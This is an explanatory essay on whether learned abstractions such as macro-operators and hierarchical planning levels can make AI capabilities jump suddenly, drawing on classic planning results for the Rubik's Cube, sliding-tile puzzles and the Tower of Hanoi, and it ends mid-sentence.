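# Can learned abstractions make AI capabilities jump suddenly, and can the jump be forecast?

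## What is meant by an abstraction, search cost and a sudden jump

In artificial intelligence, an abstraction is a reusable part or simplified description that lets a problem solver handle many problems in fewer decisions. Researchers in planning, the branch of the field that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading to a goal, learned decades ago that the right abstraction can make a hopeless search easy. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, sometimes improve abruptly after a long stretch of little progress, and one possible explanation is that training has produced a similar abstraction. The answer also matters for safety, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, lists the unpredictable emergence of new capabilities among the technical difficulties of managing AI risk.

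### A stored move on the Rubik's Cube

Each arrangement of a Rubik's Cube is a *state*, and an *operator* is a basic move that changes the state. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (Allen, Katz and colleagues, 2020) uses twelve operators, a quarter turn of each of the six faces in either direction. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) also allows half turns, which makes eighteen. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of choices at each step, and the *solution length*, d, is the number of steps in a solution. Some of Korf's eighteen choices are redundant, such as turning the same face twice in a row, and without them the branching factor settles at about 13.35.

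A program that can't tell good moves from bad ones has to try every sequence, short ones first. This is called blind search, and it tries about b to the power d sequences. For Rubik's Cube, Korf counted 243 sequences of two moves, 1.37 billion of eight, and about 250 billion billion of eighteen, which is more than the number of states the cube can be in. A search has to go about that deep, because when Korf found the shortest solutions to ten random scrambles, six took eighteen moves, three took seventeen and one took sixteen.

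Competitive cube solvers memorise sequences of turns with known effects. Allen and colleagues list the sequence L' B L F' L' B' L F, where the letters stand for the left, back and front faces and the apostrophe for an anticlockwise turn. It swaps three corner pieces and returns everything else to its place. A solver who knows it can treat the eight turns as one move. A fixed sequence of operators that is stored and used as one move is called a *macro-operator*, or macro. Korf (1985) gives a similar definition in *Macro-Operators*.

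Allen and colleagues measured how much such moves help. Their program always continued from the state with the fewest misplaced stickers, so its search was not quite blind. With quarter turns alone, it solved none of 100 hard scrambles within two million states. After they added 576 expert macros (six sequences, each in 96 rotated, mirrored or reversed versions), it solved every scramble, taking about 30,000 states on average.

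The macros reduced the amount of searching even though they raised the number of available moves from 12 to 588. Part of the gain came from needing fewer steps, because one choice now covered many turns. The rest came from a better measure of progress. A quarter turn changes 20 of the cube's 48 movable stickers, so the number of misplaced stickers is a poor guide to how close a solution is. An expert macro changes only a few stickers, which makes that number a usable guide. The solutions themselves were long, averaging 319 turns against about 60 for a human speed-solver.

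Macros are one kind of abstraction. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) mentions another, used by an early planning system called ABSTRIPS, which ignored some of the conditions that an action requires. In *A theory of abstraction*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992) describe abstraction in general as mapping a problem onto a simpler representation that leaves out details but keeps the properties that help with the original problem. In their example, a traveller going from Trento to Edinburgh first plans the flights from Milan through London and only later works out how to reach Milan airport. Reaching the airport is a *subgoal*, an intermediate condition on the way to the goal. Working out how to get there is *refinement*, which means filling in the detailed steps of a plan first made at an abstract level. A macro specifies every turn of the cube, while the flight plan omits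 most details of the journey. Both reduce the number of decisions, which is what matters for search cost, though Giunchiglia and Walsh warn that abstraction doesn't always save time.

### How a network learns, and how testers score it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of steps. For a language model, the correct output is the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text. Nobody writes the intermediate features by hand. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers may learn to detect edges and later ones may combine these into faces. An edge detector that serves thousands of different pictures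 may be an abstraction in the sense above.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually comes after this first training. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the loop. The model receives a question and writes several answers, an automatic check gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and an update to the weights makes the correct answers more likely in future. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, stresses that the judge here is a program, such as a software test or an exact-match check, and not a second model trained on human preferences. A model writing a long solution is therefore in a position somewhat like the cube solver's, with many choices in a row and a verdict only at the end. (The likeness is loose. What the model has already learned weights its choices heavily, so it isn't searching blind.)

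Testers often report a score called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. If further training lifts its pass@1 from 1% to 60%, the model has become more reliable at producing a solution it could already produce, although the pass@1 curve looks as if it has gained a new ability.

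### Sudden over what interval, and unforeseen by whom

A *capability jump* is a gain over a stated interval that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. The interval needs stating because people use "jump" for three different comparisons.

One comparison is between different steps of a single network's training run, during which the network's size stays the same. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the best-known case, grokking, in which a network improves abruptly on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training data.

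Another comparison is between finished models of different sizes, or models trained with different amounts of computation. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Because the models are unevenly spaced in size, the gains are easier to compare per doubling of size: about 6 points over the first gap and about 19 over the second. The rise steepened about threefold, not tenfold as the raw gains suggest. The score may jump suddenly somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but three models are too few to show it. The scoring is also disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that all-or-nothing marking makes smooth improvement look abrupt.

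The public sees capabilities change over calendar time, as each release replaces the last. Jumps over this interval are the hardest to interpret because so much changes at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later-stage training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A jump between two releases could come from any of these, or from better software around the model.

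A jump over one interval may not appear over another. A network might learn one skill within a hundredth of its training run, while its average score on a broad test climbs smoothly because the test covers hundreds of skills learned at different times. Two models released a year apart can differ sharply even if every step between them was gradual.

"Sudden" also differs from "unforeseen", although the literature often merges them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition of an emergent ability is the most used in academic work. In the wording that *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, which is a claim about steepness. The definition also includes a claim about forecasting, that extrapolation from small models would not have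 predicted the ability.

Whether a gain is sudden is a separate question from whether it can be forecast. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that certain abilities might appear once a model's training error falls below a particular threshold. If researchers could find such thresholds, which is so far a hope for future work, they could forecast an abrupt gain. An ability can also improve steadily and still surprise everyone because nobody was testing for it.

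The steepness of a jump can be read off a curve once the axes are fixed, but *Emergence* (2025) points out that surprise depends on the observer. A claim that a jump was unforeseen is therefore incomplete without specifying which forecast missed it. By definition, extrapolating from earlier scores does not predict a capability jump, but a forecast based on some other measurement might.

### What would count for or against the hypothesis

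There is some reason to expect new abstractions to bring sudden jumps in capability. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) describes a pattern in the history of mathematics in which work with existing methods yields less and less until a new formalism makes the problem much easier to solve. For example, Napier, tired of long multiplications, invented logarithms to replace them with additions. But these are selected episodes from human history, and we can't infer from them whether a network's jumps have the same cause.

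The hypothesis that they do needs a form in which it could turn out to be false. If the discovery of an abstraction explains a given jump, then:

1. A reusable part has formed, one that serves many problems and isn't a memorised answer to a few.
2. It formed at the jump or just before it.
3. Removing it removes the gain, and supplying it early brings the gain forward.
4. The gain is larger on longer problems.

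Evidence from planners, from networks in training and from released models supports the hypothesis only as far as it passes these four tests.

A steep rise in score is not enough to pass any of these tests. Krakauer and colleagues would similarly reserve the word "emergence" for cases where success at a task comes with new, simplified representations inside the network. Finding those requires examining the network's internals. The tools for doing this are imperfect, so failing to find a reusable part is weaker evidence than finding one.

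The test includes timing because a network can contain a reusable part that has nothing to do with the jump. If the part was complete long before the jump, something else must have kept the score low, and if it appeared afterwards, it may be a by-product. "Just before" has to allow for some delay, because a network may need further training before it uses a new part, but the longer the delay allowed, the weaker the test. Researchers can check the timing within a training run by saving copies of the network at regular intervals. Outsiders mostly can't do this for commercial releases, because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models.

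Experiments that remove an abstraction or supply it early come closest to showing cause. As a control in the cube experiment, Allen and colleagues gave their program 576 random macros of the same lengths as the expert ones. With these the program solved nothing, and its best attempts left about 16 stickers misplaced, compared with about 12 when it used quarter turns alone. This suggests the expert macros helped because of the particular sequences they contained, rather than because the program had stored sequences to use.

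Supplying an abstraction can also help a language model. In *RLAD* (2025), adding a written abstraction to the prompt improved results across 37 kinds of task outside mathematics, by 18% on average and by 30% for the best abstraction. Some of the abstractions were step-by-step procedures, much like macros, while others warned against a bad approach. These improvements don't show that a model's own discovery of an abstraction caused a jump during training. Evidence for that would be a jump that happens earlier when the model is given the abstraction.

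The prediction that an abstraction helps more on longer problems follows from the search arithmetic. An eight-turn macro is useless on a two-turn scramble but may be decisive on an eighteen-turn one. For a language model, the *problem length*, L, is the number of steps it must get right in sequence to solve a problem. Better accuracy on each step would also produce larger gains on longer problems, even without a new abstraction. If a model improves from getting each step right 90% of the time to 95%, its success rate rises from 81% to 90% on two-step problems and from 12% to 36% on twenty-step problems. So a gain that grows with length doesn't establish the abstraction hypothesis, though a gain that was the same at every length would count against it.

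Comparing success rates across problem lengths might separate the two. If the model has only become more careful, its accuracy on short problems should predict its accuracy on long ones, and at 95% reliability per step it should solve about 36% of twenty-step problems. If it has instead learned to do five steps as one, with the same 95% reliability for each combined step, a twenty-step problem takes four decisions and the success rate should be about 81%.

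## How macro-operators and abstraction levels cut search cost

Solving Rubik's Cube divides naturally into subgoals, one for each small cube (or *cubie*) that has to end up in the right position and orientation. The General Problem Solver, an early planning program by Newell and Simon, achieved such subgoals one at a time and never disturbed an earlier one. That can't work on the cube because, as Korf pointed out in 1985, a solver generally has to move cubies that are already in place to position the others, and every published method does so.

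Brute force and simple guided search also fail on the cube. It has about 4 × 10^19 states, and Korf calculated that a brute-force search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it. A guided search needs an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, so Korf tried four natural ones, such as the number of cubies already in place. He tested them on the 2×2×2 cube, which has 3.7 million states, few enough for a program to compute each one's true distance from the goal. The average distance was 8.76 moves. Whatever score an estimate gave, the states with that score were nearly always within 10% of this average, and the states rated nearest to the goal were further from it than average.

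### One macro for each position of each piece

Korf's answer was a program called the Macro Problem Solver. Each of its macros achieves one more subgoal. A macro may disturb earlier subgoals partway through, as long as it restores them by its last move.

The simplest example is the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 frame with one blank square. Nine variables describe a state: the positions of the blank and the eight tiles. The program puts the blank in place first, then tile 1, then tile 2, and so on. It stores its macros in a table with one column for each variable and one row for each position. The entry for tile 3 in position 6 is a sequence of moves that brings tile 3 to its goal position and returns the blank, tile 1 and tile 2 to theirs. It works wherever the remaining tiles are.

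The program then solves the puzzle by looking up macros in the table. In Korf's worked example, the blank starts in the bottom right corner, and its column gives a two-move macro that takes it to the centre. Tile 1 is now one square to the right of its home, and a four-move macro moves the blank around a small loop that puts the tile in place. Tile 2 needs ten moves. Tiles 3 and 4 are already home, tile 5 needs twelve moves and tile 6 needs four, after which the last two tiles must also be in place. The program makes 32 moves in total without choosing between alternatives.

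The table is small because its size comes from adding the numbers of positions each piece can take, while the number of states comes from multiplying them. The blank can be in nine positions. Once it is in the centre, tile 1 has eight possible positions, tile 2 has seven, and so on down to three for tile 6. Multiplying these numbers gives 181,440 states, and adding them gives 42 table entries. Seven entries contain no moves because the piece is already home, so 35 macros are enough to solve every state. In general, n variables with v values each have v^n states but need only n × v entries. Ten variables with ten values each have 10 billion states, and a table of 100 entries covers them.

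The same arithmetic makes an incomplete table surprisingly weak. A solver that relies on the table alone needs the right entry in every column, and Korf proved that, across all starting states, the entry needed in one column is independent of the entries needed in the others. Suppose the ten-by-ten table has only five of the ten entries in each column. It then solves 0.5^10 of the starting states, or about one in a thousand. With nine entries in each column it solves 35%, and with all ten it solves everything. A program that collected macros at a steady rate could therefore show a steep rise in problems solved near the end, with no single macro responsible for it. (Korf didn't run this experiment, and a solver that could fall back on search would do better with a partial table.)

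For the full cube, the table has 238 macros of up to 14 moves, and its solutions average 86.38 moves. In an informal survey by Korf, ten people who could solve the cube averaged 125 moves. Both averages count a half turn as one move. On the Eight Puzzle, the Macro Problem Solver averaged 39.78 moves and people averaged 38. All of these solutions are much longer than the shortest possible. Korf's later work found, for example, that random cube scrambles need only 16 to 18 moves. The Macro Problem Solver avoids search but produces long solutions, which can exceed the shortest ones by a factor of at most the number of subgoals.

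### Why learning the table costs about as much as solving one puzzle

Korf's learning program fills the table with a single search that starts from the solved puzzle. The program tries sequences of moves, short ones first, and checks what each one changes. Suppose a sequence leaves the blank, tile 1 and tile 2 where they were but moves tile 3 to position 6. The reverse sequence brings tile 3 home from position 6, so it goes into the table slot for tile 3 at position 6. The same search fills every column because the program looks for sequences with small net effects rather than a solution to one particular scramble.

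The program can also halve the depth of the search, because any macro splits into two halves that meet at an intermediate arrangement. It searches to half the macro's length, stores what it finds and looks for matching pairs. For a twelve-move macro on the cube, with the branching factor of 13.35 from the previous section, this cuts the work from about 32 trillion sequences to under 6 million. In practice, memory limited the search. The program stored about 50,000 states, found all the macros of up to nine moves, and filled the last seven slots by joining macros it already had. The run took less than 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX minicomputer.

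Korf compared the time needed to learn the macros with the time needed to solve a single puzzle without them. The solver without macros has the same list of subgoals and may also search from both ends. It must search for a path from each subgoal to the next, and it spends most of its time on the longest of these paths. The learning program has to search just as deep, once, so it takes about the same time, but it produces a method for every starting state instead of a single solution. In the Eight Puzzle, for example, the hardest position is 30 moves from the goal, but successive subgoals are never more than 14 moves apart. Korf likened this to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the longest gap between stones matters more than the width of the stream.

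The comparison assumes that the subgoals are already given. Korf chose them and their order himself, and his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* (1983), leaves choosing them automatically to further research. The thesis does report that, in some cases, even randomly generated subgoals lead to an efficient method, so the choice may not always need much insight. It also explains why learning can help when the structure of a single puzzle offers no shortcut. A collection of puzzles may share structure, and the solver can spread the work of finding it over all of them.

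### What the puzzle has to be like

The table works only if the right macro for a piece doesn't depend on the pieces still out of place. Otherwise, the first column would need different entries for different arrangements of the other pieces, in the worst case one for every state, and the saving would disappear.

Korf's term for the property that prevents this is *operator decomposability*. An operator is totally decomposable if its effect on each variable depends only on that variable's own value. Turns of the cube are totally decomposable because where a turn sends a cubie depends only on where the cubie was. A solver can therefore place the cubies in any order.

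Korf proved that a weaker property, serial decomposability, is also enough to guarantee a macro table. A problem has this property if its variables can be ordered so that an operator's effect on each one depends only on its own value and the values of those before it. In the Eight Puzzle, whether a tile can move depends on where the blank is, so the blank has to come first. The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case because only one order works. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Whether a disk can move depends on the position of every smaller disk, so the disks must be ordered from smallest to largest.

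Whether the operators are decomposable depends on how the puzzle is described as well as on the puzzle itself. The nine variables above record which square each tile is in. Recording which tile is in each square would give the same information, but the operators would no longer be decomposable and the method would in general fail. Neural networks form their own internal descriptions during training, so a change of description might similarly make a short list of reusable procedures possible where none was possible before. This is only an analogy, because Korf's theorem covers problems with exact rules and a known set of operators.

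### Planning in levels

Many problems don't decompose this neatly. Planning in levels, as in the journey from Trento to Edinburgh, still requires search, but splits it into short pieces because each step of an abstract plan becomes a subgoal at the next level down.

*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) applies this to the Tower of Hanoi. The most abstract level ignores every disk except the largest, so the plan is a single move. The next level adds the second-largest disk, which has to move out of the way before that move and back on top after it, so the plan grows to three moves. Adding a third disk makes it seven. The planner never searches far ahead, because at each level it only fills short gaps in an existing plan.

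For a problem with a branching factor of 4 and a solution of 27 steps, blind search examines about 4^27 nodes, or 1.8 × 10^16, where a node is one partial sequence that the program examines. Suppose instead that the program plans at three levels of abstraction, and that filling any gap in the plan takes three steps, which means examining 4^3 = 64 nodes. The top level has one gap, between the start and the goal, and filling it gives a three-step plan. Each of these steps leaves a gap at the middle level, and filling all three gives a nine-step plan. Filling the nine gaps this leaves at the bottom level gives the 27 steps. The planner has filled 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 gaps at 64 nodes each, or 832 nodes in all. At a million nodes a second, the blind search would take about 570 years and the search in levels less than a thousandth of a second.

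The general formula follows the same steps. If each gap takes g steps and there are l levels, the solution length d is g^l. The number of gaps is 1 + g + g² + ... + g^(l−1), which equals (d − 1)/(g − 1), and each gap costs b^g nodes. The total cost is therefore

(d − 1)/(g − 1) × b^g.

Longer problems increase d but leave b and g as they were, so the cost grows in proportion to d. This is the fall from exponential to linear cost that Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, derived, and Montgomery and Durfee credit the result to work by Korf in 1987 as well. With b = 4 and g = 3 it looks like this:

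| Solution length | Levels | Nodes in blind search | Gaps | Nodes in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 9 | 2 | 262,144 | 4 | 256 |
| 27 | 3 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 13 | 832 |
| 81 | 4 | 5.8 × 10^48 | 40 | 2,560 |

A single abstract level reduces search much less. If the planner searches directly for a nine-step abstract plan and then fills nine gaps of three steps, the 27-step problem takes 4^9 + 9 × 64 = 262,720 nodes. Blind search would take 1.8 × 10^16, but the growth is still exponential. Knoblock's analysis, as Montgomery and Durfee restate it, gives about √d × b^√d nodes when the abstract plan and each gap are equally long. One abstract level therefore reduces the exponent from d to √d, and eliminating exponential growth takes a hierarchy that deepens as problems get longer. With b = 4, the number of nodes blind search needs for a 10-step problem would be enough for about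 70 steps with one abstract level. If language models gain abstractions in a similar way, we might expect a single discovery to raise the limit on problem length, not remove it.

Macros can also form levels, but the search cost is calculated differently. Korf's thesis treats named roads as macros for finding one's way, and a driver who uses a main road only has to search for a way onto it and a way off. Bacchus and Yang note in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that each refinement in such a hierarchy has two gaps to fill, at the head and the tail, however long the plan is. The 832-node calculation instead applies to hierarchies in which every step of the abstract plan leaves a gap.

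### How much depends on the assumptions

The linear result needs five assumptions, which Montgomery and Durfee take over from Knoblock:

1. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution length.
2. Each level makes the plan longer by the same factor.
3. The gaps are all the same size.
4. The final plan is longer than the shortest possible plan by no more than a constant factor.
5. The planner never has to revise anything outside the gap it is working on.

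Small violations of these assumptions can make the search much larger. If one of the 13 gaps in the example takes nine steps to fill instead of three, filling it requires searching 262,144 nodes, about 300 times as many as the entire original search. Bacchus and Yang point out that the same thing happens when gaps interact. If the planner can fill three gaps separately, it searches 3 × 64 = 192 nodes, but if the steps that fill one can spoil another, it has to search for all nine steps together, which again takes 262,144 nodes. The fifth assumption also fails whenever an abstract plan has no workable refinement.

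Knoblock concedes in *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* (1990) that the assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. The Tower of Hanoi satisfies all of them. When Montgomery and Durfee timed a planner on it, the time grew exponentially with solution length without abstraction and linearly with abstraction. This confirms the derivation but doesn't show how often other problems satisfy the assumptions.

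If the gaps are independent, different computers can fill them at the same time. With nine computers, the 27-step example takes as long as three searches of 64 nodes, one for each level. Montgomery and Durfee showed that the time then grows with the logarithm of the solution length, as long as handing out the pieces and collecting the results adds little time. Their Tower of Hanoi simulation matched this prediction.

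Abstraction's savings also look larger when the baseline is blind search. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (1990), Knoblock found that abstraction gave an exponential saving over breadth-first search, which explores the whole space. The saving over depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails, was smaller and depended on how often the planner had to back up, because a planner that rarely makes a wrong turn does little unnecessary search.

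This matters for language models, whose training already steers them towards likely steps. We can roughly represent that guidance as a low branching factor, say b = 1.1. A 27-step problem then needs about 13 nodes with a flat search and 17 with a search in levels, so the levels add a little work. At 81 steps, the flat search needs about 2,250 nodes and the search in levels about 53. A solver that is already good may therefore gain nothing from an abstraction on problems of moderate length but a great deal on longer ones, so a test with only moderate-length problems could miss the discovery.

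### ALPINE

People designed the levels in most early planners by hand. Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* describes ALPINE, a program that builds them from the definition of a problem. ALPINE identifies which conditions can interact and assigns them to levels so that achieving a condition at a lower level never disturbs one already achieved at a higher level. This property, which Knoblock calls *ordered monotonicity*, preserves the structure of the abstract plan during refinement but doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists.

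In one of Knoblock's test domains, a robot moves boxes between rooms and can open and close the doors. If the task is to move boxes, the doors are a detail, because the robot can open them as it goes. If the task is to close a particular door, that door's state matters more, because the robot may have to plan a route to reach it. The right abstraction therefore depends on the goal, so ALPINE builds a separate hierarchy for each problem. Building a hierarchy took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds of processor time in the domains Knoblock tested.

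ALPINE supplied its abstraction levels to a planner called PRODIGY, which then found shorter solutions in less time than it did without them. The levels worked about as well as handwritten search advice and better than those from an earlier system, ABSTRIPS. However, ALPINE needs an explicit statement of what each operator requires and changes, which a neural network in training doesn't have.

### Macros that a program finds by trial

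Allen and colleagues asked how much a planner can do without that statement. Their program can try an operator in a simulator and observe the result, but it has no description of the rules. As described in the previous section, macros from human experts helped it with Rubik's Cube. In the main experiments, the program had to find its own macros.

The program starts from a random state and tries sequences of operators, prioritizing short ones that change few variables. It then keeps the sequences that changed the fewest variables, which Allen and colleagues call macros with focused effects. On the 15-puzzle, a 4×4 version of the Eight Puzzle, it kept 192 macros after 32,000 simulated moves. On the cube, it kept 576 after a million.

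The planner generated an average of 30,840 states to solve a 15-puzzle with basic moves alone, and 4,952 with the focused macros. With 192 random macros of the same lengths, it generated 72,542, more than twice as many as with no macros. On the cube, the focused macros let the planner solve all 100 of the scrambles it had failed to solve with basic moves. It generated an average of 171,331 states, still far more than it needed with the expert macros.

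The planner has to learn the macros only once. On the 15-puzzle, they save about 26,000 states per solution, which makes up for the states used in learning by the end of the second puzzle. On the cube, they reduce the search even for a single scramble: learning the macros and finding one average solution takes about 1.2 million states in total, while the planner without macros had still failed at two million.

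As with Korf's table, the drawback is longer solutions. This planner's cube solutions averaged 378 quarter turns, far more than Korf's 86 moves, even allowing for his counting a half turn as one move. Korf's program has a complete table of macros and doesn't search, while this planner still searches, guided by the number of unsolved variables.

An experiment with an artificial puzzle suggests why small net effects help so much. Allen and colleagues invented a suitcase lock and varied how many dials each operator turned at once. With ten dials of two digits each and one dial per operator, the number of wrong dials perfectly measured the distance to the goal. The correlation between the two fell to 0.20 at an average of two dials per operator and to 0.11 at three. The number of states the planner had to generate rose roughly exponentially with the number of dials each operator turned.

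This also helps explain why Korf found no useful estimate for the 2×2×2 cube. His four estimates did not guide a solver limited to single twists, each of which moves half the cubies.

The macros were also reusable. When Allen and colleagues replaced the usual goals with random ones, the macros still solved every puzzle with about the same effort (4,780 states for the 15-puzzle and 152,504 for the cube). Results were mixed in six standard planning domains. In the Tower of Hanoi, eight macros cut the average from 78,434 states to 6,359 and raised the share of problems solved from 78% to 100%. In Depot, eight macros lowered the share solved from 74% to 60%.

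## When abstractions fail to pay, and what it costs to find them

A macro shortens the solution, but it adds a choice at every step of the search, including the many steps where it doesn't help. Allen and colleagues' planner solved fewer Depot problems with eight macros than with none, and simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen.

### Fewer steps, more choices

In a problem with four operators and a 12-step solution, blind search examines 4^12, or about 17 million, nodes. If the program has stored six three-step macros, including one for each three-step segment of the solution, it has ten choices at each decision instead of four. But it makes only four decisions, so the search examines 10^4, or 10,000, nodes.

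With sixty macros there are 64 choices at each step, and 64^4 is 17 million again. The two searches are the same size because there are only 64 possible sequences of three operators. A program with sixty macros has stored nearly all of them and learned almost nothing about which ones are useful. In general, if there are b operators, macros of k steps that cover the whole solution stop shrinking the search once there are b^k − b of them, which is 60 for three-step macros and 4,092 for six-step ones. A program can therefore store many more long macros than short ones before the benefit disappears, although a long macro usually fits fewer situations.

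The solution may also contain segments that no macro covers. Each of these takes three decisions, compared with one for a covered segment. The third column below is for a program that has six macros throughout. The fourth is for a program that stores only the macros this solution needs, one at a time.

| Segments covered | Decisions | Nodes with six macros | Nodes with only the needed macros |
|---|---|---|---|
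| 0 | 12 | 10^12 | 16.8 million |
| 1 | 10 | 10^10 | 9.8 million |
| 2 | 8 | 10^8 | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 6 | 10^6 | 118,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 10^4 | 4,096 |

Searching with six macros that cover one segment takes about 600 times as much effort as searching with no macros, and if they cover two segments it still takes six times as much. The macros start to reduce search effort when they cover three segments.

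Suppose the program must stop after 100,000 nodes. In both columns, it then fails in every row except the last. With six macros, each newly covered segment reduces the number of nodes needed by the same factor of 100, but a tester who records only whether the program solved the problem sees four failures and then a success, so steady progress shows up as a sudden success. The timing also depends on the limit, since with ten million nodes the same program would succeed one segment earlier.

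This complicates the test of removing an abstraction to see whether the gain disappears. If each segment needs its own macro, removing any of the four brings back the failure. Removing the last one learned would therefore show that it was necessary, but not that it contributed more than the others.

### The utility problem

Researchers encountered this trade-off in the 1980s with PRODIGY, the planner that later used ALPINE's hierarchies. PRODIGY learned from its own attempts through explanation-based learning, which meant working out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turning the explanation into a rule for similar choices. A rule saves search when it applies, but the planner has to keep checking whether it does. If each check takes a millisecond and the planner makes 10,000 of them, the rule has to save more than ten seconds of search to make the planner faster overall.

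Stored knowledge can take more computation to consider at each step than it saves in search, a difficulty called the *utility problem*. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) stated the general condition that the total benefit of using the knowledge must exceed the total computation spent testing whether it applies. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) warned that learned rules may fail this condition in practice, and described a system that weighs the benefits of what it learns against the computation required. *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* describes one response, a program called ULS that compares whole sets of rules by their utility and accepts approximate rules.

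Some problems suit this kind of learning better than others. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, PRODIGY's success depends on finding explanations that aren't recursive. A recursive explanation explains one case through a smaller case of the same kind, as when moving a block in a tower first requires moving the block above it. When the explanation is recursive, a fixed rule learned from a tower of three blocks may be no use for a tower of six.

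*Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2005) measured how much macros increase the time spent on each state the planner evaluates. One version of the system added two macros of two steps each to the definition of a planning domain, so that the planner treated them as ordinary operators. In Satellite, where the planner must point satellites at targets and take pictures, the time per evaluated state rose 7.7-fold on average and 14-fold at worst. In Depots it rose sixfold. In Rovers it fell slightly, because the shorter search left less bookkeeping.

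Adding two macros to the planner's five operators can make each state much slower to evaluate. The planner lists every combination of objects to which an operator could apply, and it uses this list whenever it estimates the distance to the goal. A macro usually adds many more combinations than a single operator does because it involves more objects. The list grew sixfold in Satellite and threefold in Depots, but only by 4% in Rovers. At the average time per state in Satellite, the macros had to cut the number of evaluated states by a factor of 7.7 before they saved any search time. Performance generally improved in all three domains, but the planner ran out of memory on three Satellite problems and could no longer solve them.

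In the other version, the planner kept the macros separate and tried one only if all its steps appeared in a solution to a simplified problem. The average processing time per node was at most 11% higher than without macros. The benefits still varied widely between domains. In Optical Telegraph, the planner solved 13 of 48 problems without macros and 12 more with them. In one of the two Pipesworld domains, the planner with macros solved four new problems but failed on three that it had solved without them. In Airport, macros reduced the search but hardly changed the running time, most of which was spent on preparation.

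### Storing a macro only where the search gets stuck

Micro-Hillary, a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles, avoids much of this overhead by learning selectively. It uses hill climbing, taking the first move it finds that improves a score. Only when no single move improves the score does it search for a sequence that does, which it stores as a macro. On the 15-puzzle it learned about 14 macros, which cut the average work per puzzle from 221,552 operator applications to 688. Learning them took about 498,000 applications, so the total savings exceeded the work of learning by the third puzzle.

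A looser rule worked less well. When the program could also store sequences that began where an ordinary move would have helped, it ended up with 42 macros and did twice as much work per puzzle.

The choice of score mattered more, and a score that guides search better can make reusable macros harder to find. Micro-Hillary's usual score rewards placing the tiles in order, row by row. An alternative score, which adds up every tile's distance from its home square, is a much better guide for a standard search without macros. Yet with this score, Micro-Hillary needed 460 times as much work to learn, stored 730 macros and then did 17 times as much work per puzzle. The row-by-row score keeps leading the program into the same few situations, such as having nine tiles in place and the tenth one square to the right of its home, so a macro for that situation can be reused many times. With the distance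 score, tiles can reach their home squares in any order, so situations seldom repeat.

The row-by-row macros also worked on much larger puzzles. After practising on boards no larger than 6×6, the program solved puzzles of up to 50×50. Its designers proved that one of its macro sets solves any solvable N×N puzzle with at most 288N³ operator applications. Without macros the bound also grows with N³, but it is nearly 500 million times larger. An abstraction can therefore make a problem practical to solve without changing how fast the number of steps grows with the problem's size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the program could not solve towers taller than those it had practised on, because they need longer macros than the ones it had learned.

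Hill climbing also makes surplus macros less harmful. Suppose that in the twelve-step example the program always recognises the right choice once it has tried it. Without macros it tries at most four operators at each of 12 steps, or 48 in all. Six macros reduce this maximum to 40, saving only eight tries, whereas they reduced blind search by a factor of 1,700. Sixty macros raise the maximum to 256. As Knoblock found on the Tower of Hanoi, abstraction saves less when the original search would have explored less.

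An abstraction can also provide the guidance itself. A program can estimate the distance from a state to the goal by solving a simplified version of the problem, but that takes search as well. Holte, Perez and colleagues generalised a theorem by Valtorta about how much. If the program finds its estimates by blind search in the simplified problem, then for every state that a blind search of the original would have to examine, it must examine either that state or its simplified counterpart. If the simplification only relaxes the rules and keeps all the states distinct, the program therefore examines at least as many states as a blind search would. It can examine fewer if the simplification merges many states into one, because the work on a merged state can then serve all of them.

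### Abstract plans that lead nowhere

Knoblock's derivation that abstraction reduces planning complexity from exponential to linear assumes that the planner can fill in the details of every abstract plan. Bacchus and Yang had seen this assumption fail in experiments with the planners ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK. Abstraction made search more efficient only when the planner could fill in the details of most of its abstract plans. When it couldn't, abstraction sometimes made search less efficient.

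In Bacchus and Yang's model, each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and the planner can refine each of those further with probability p. On average, then, pB of a plan's refinements can be refined further. When every refinement of a plan fails, the planner goes back up and tries another plan.

The mathematics is that of a branching process, which also describes whether a family line dies out. Bacchus and Yang use the function

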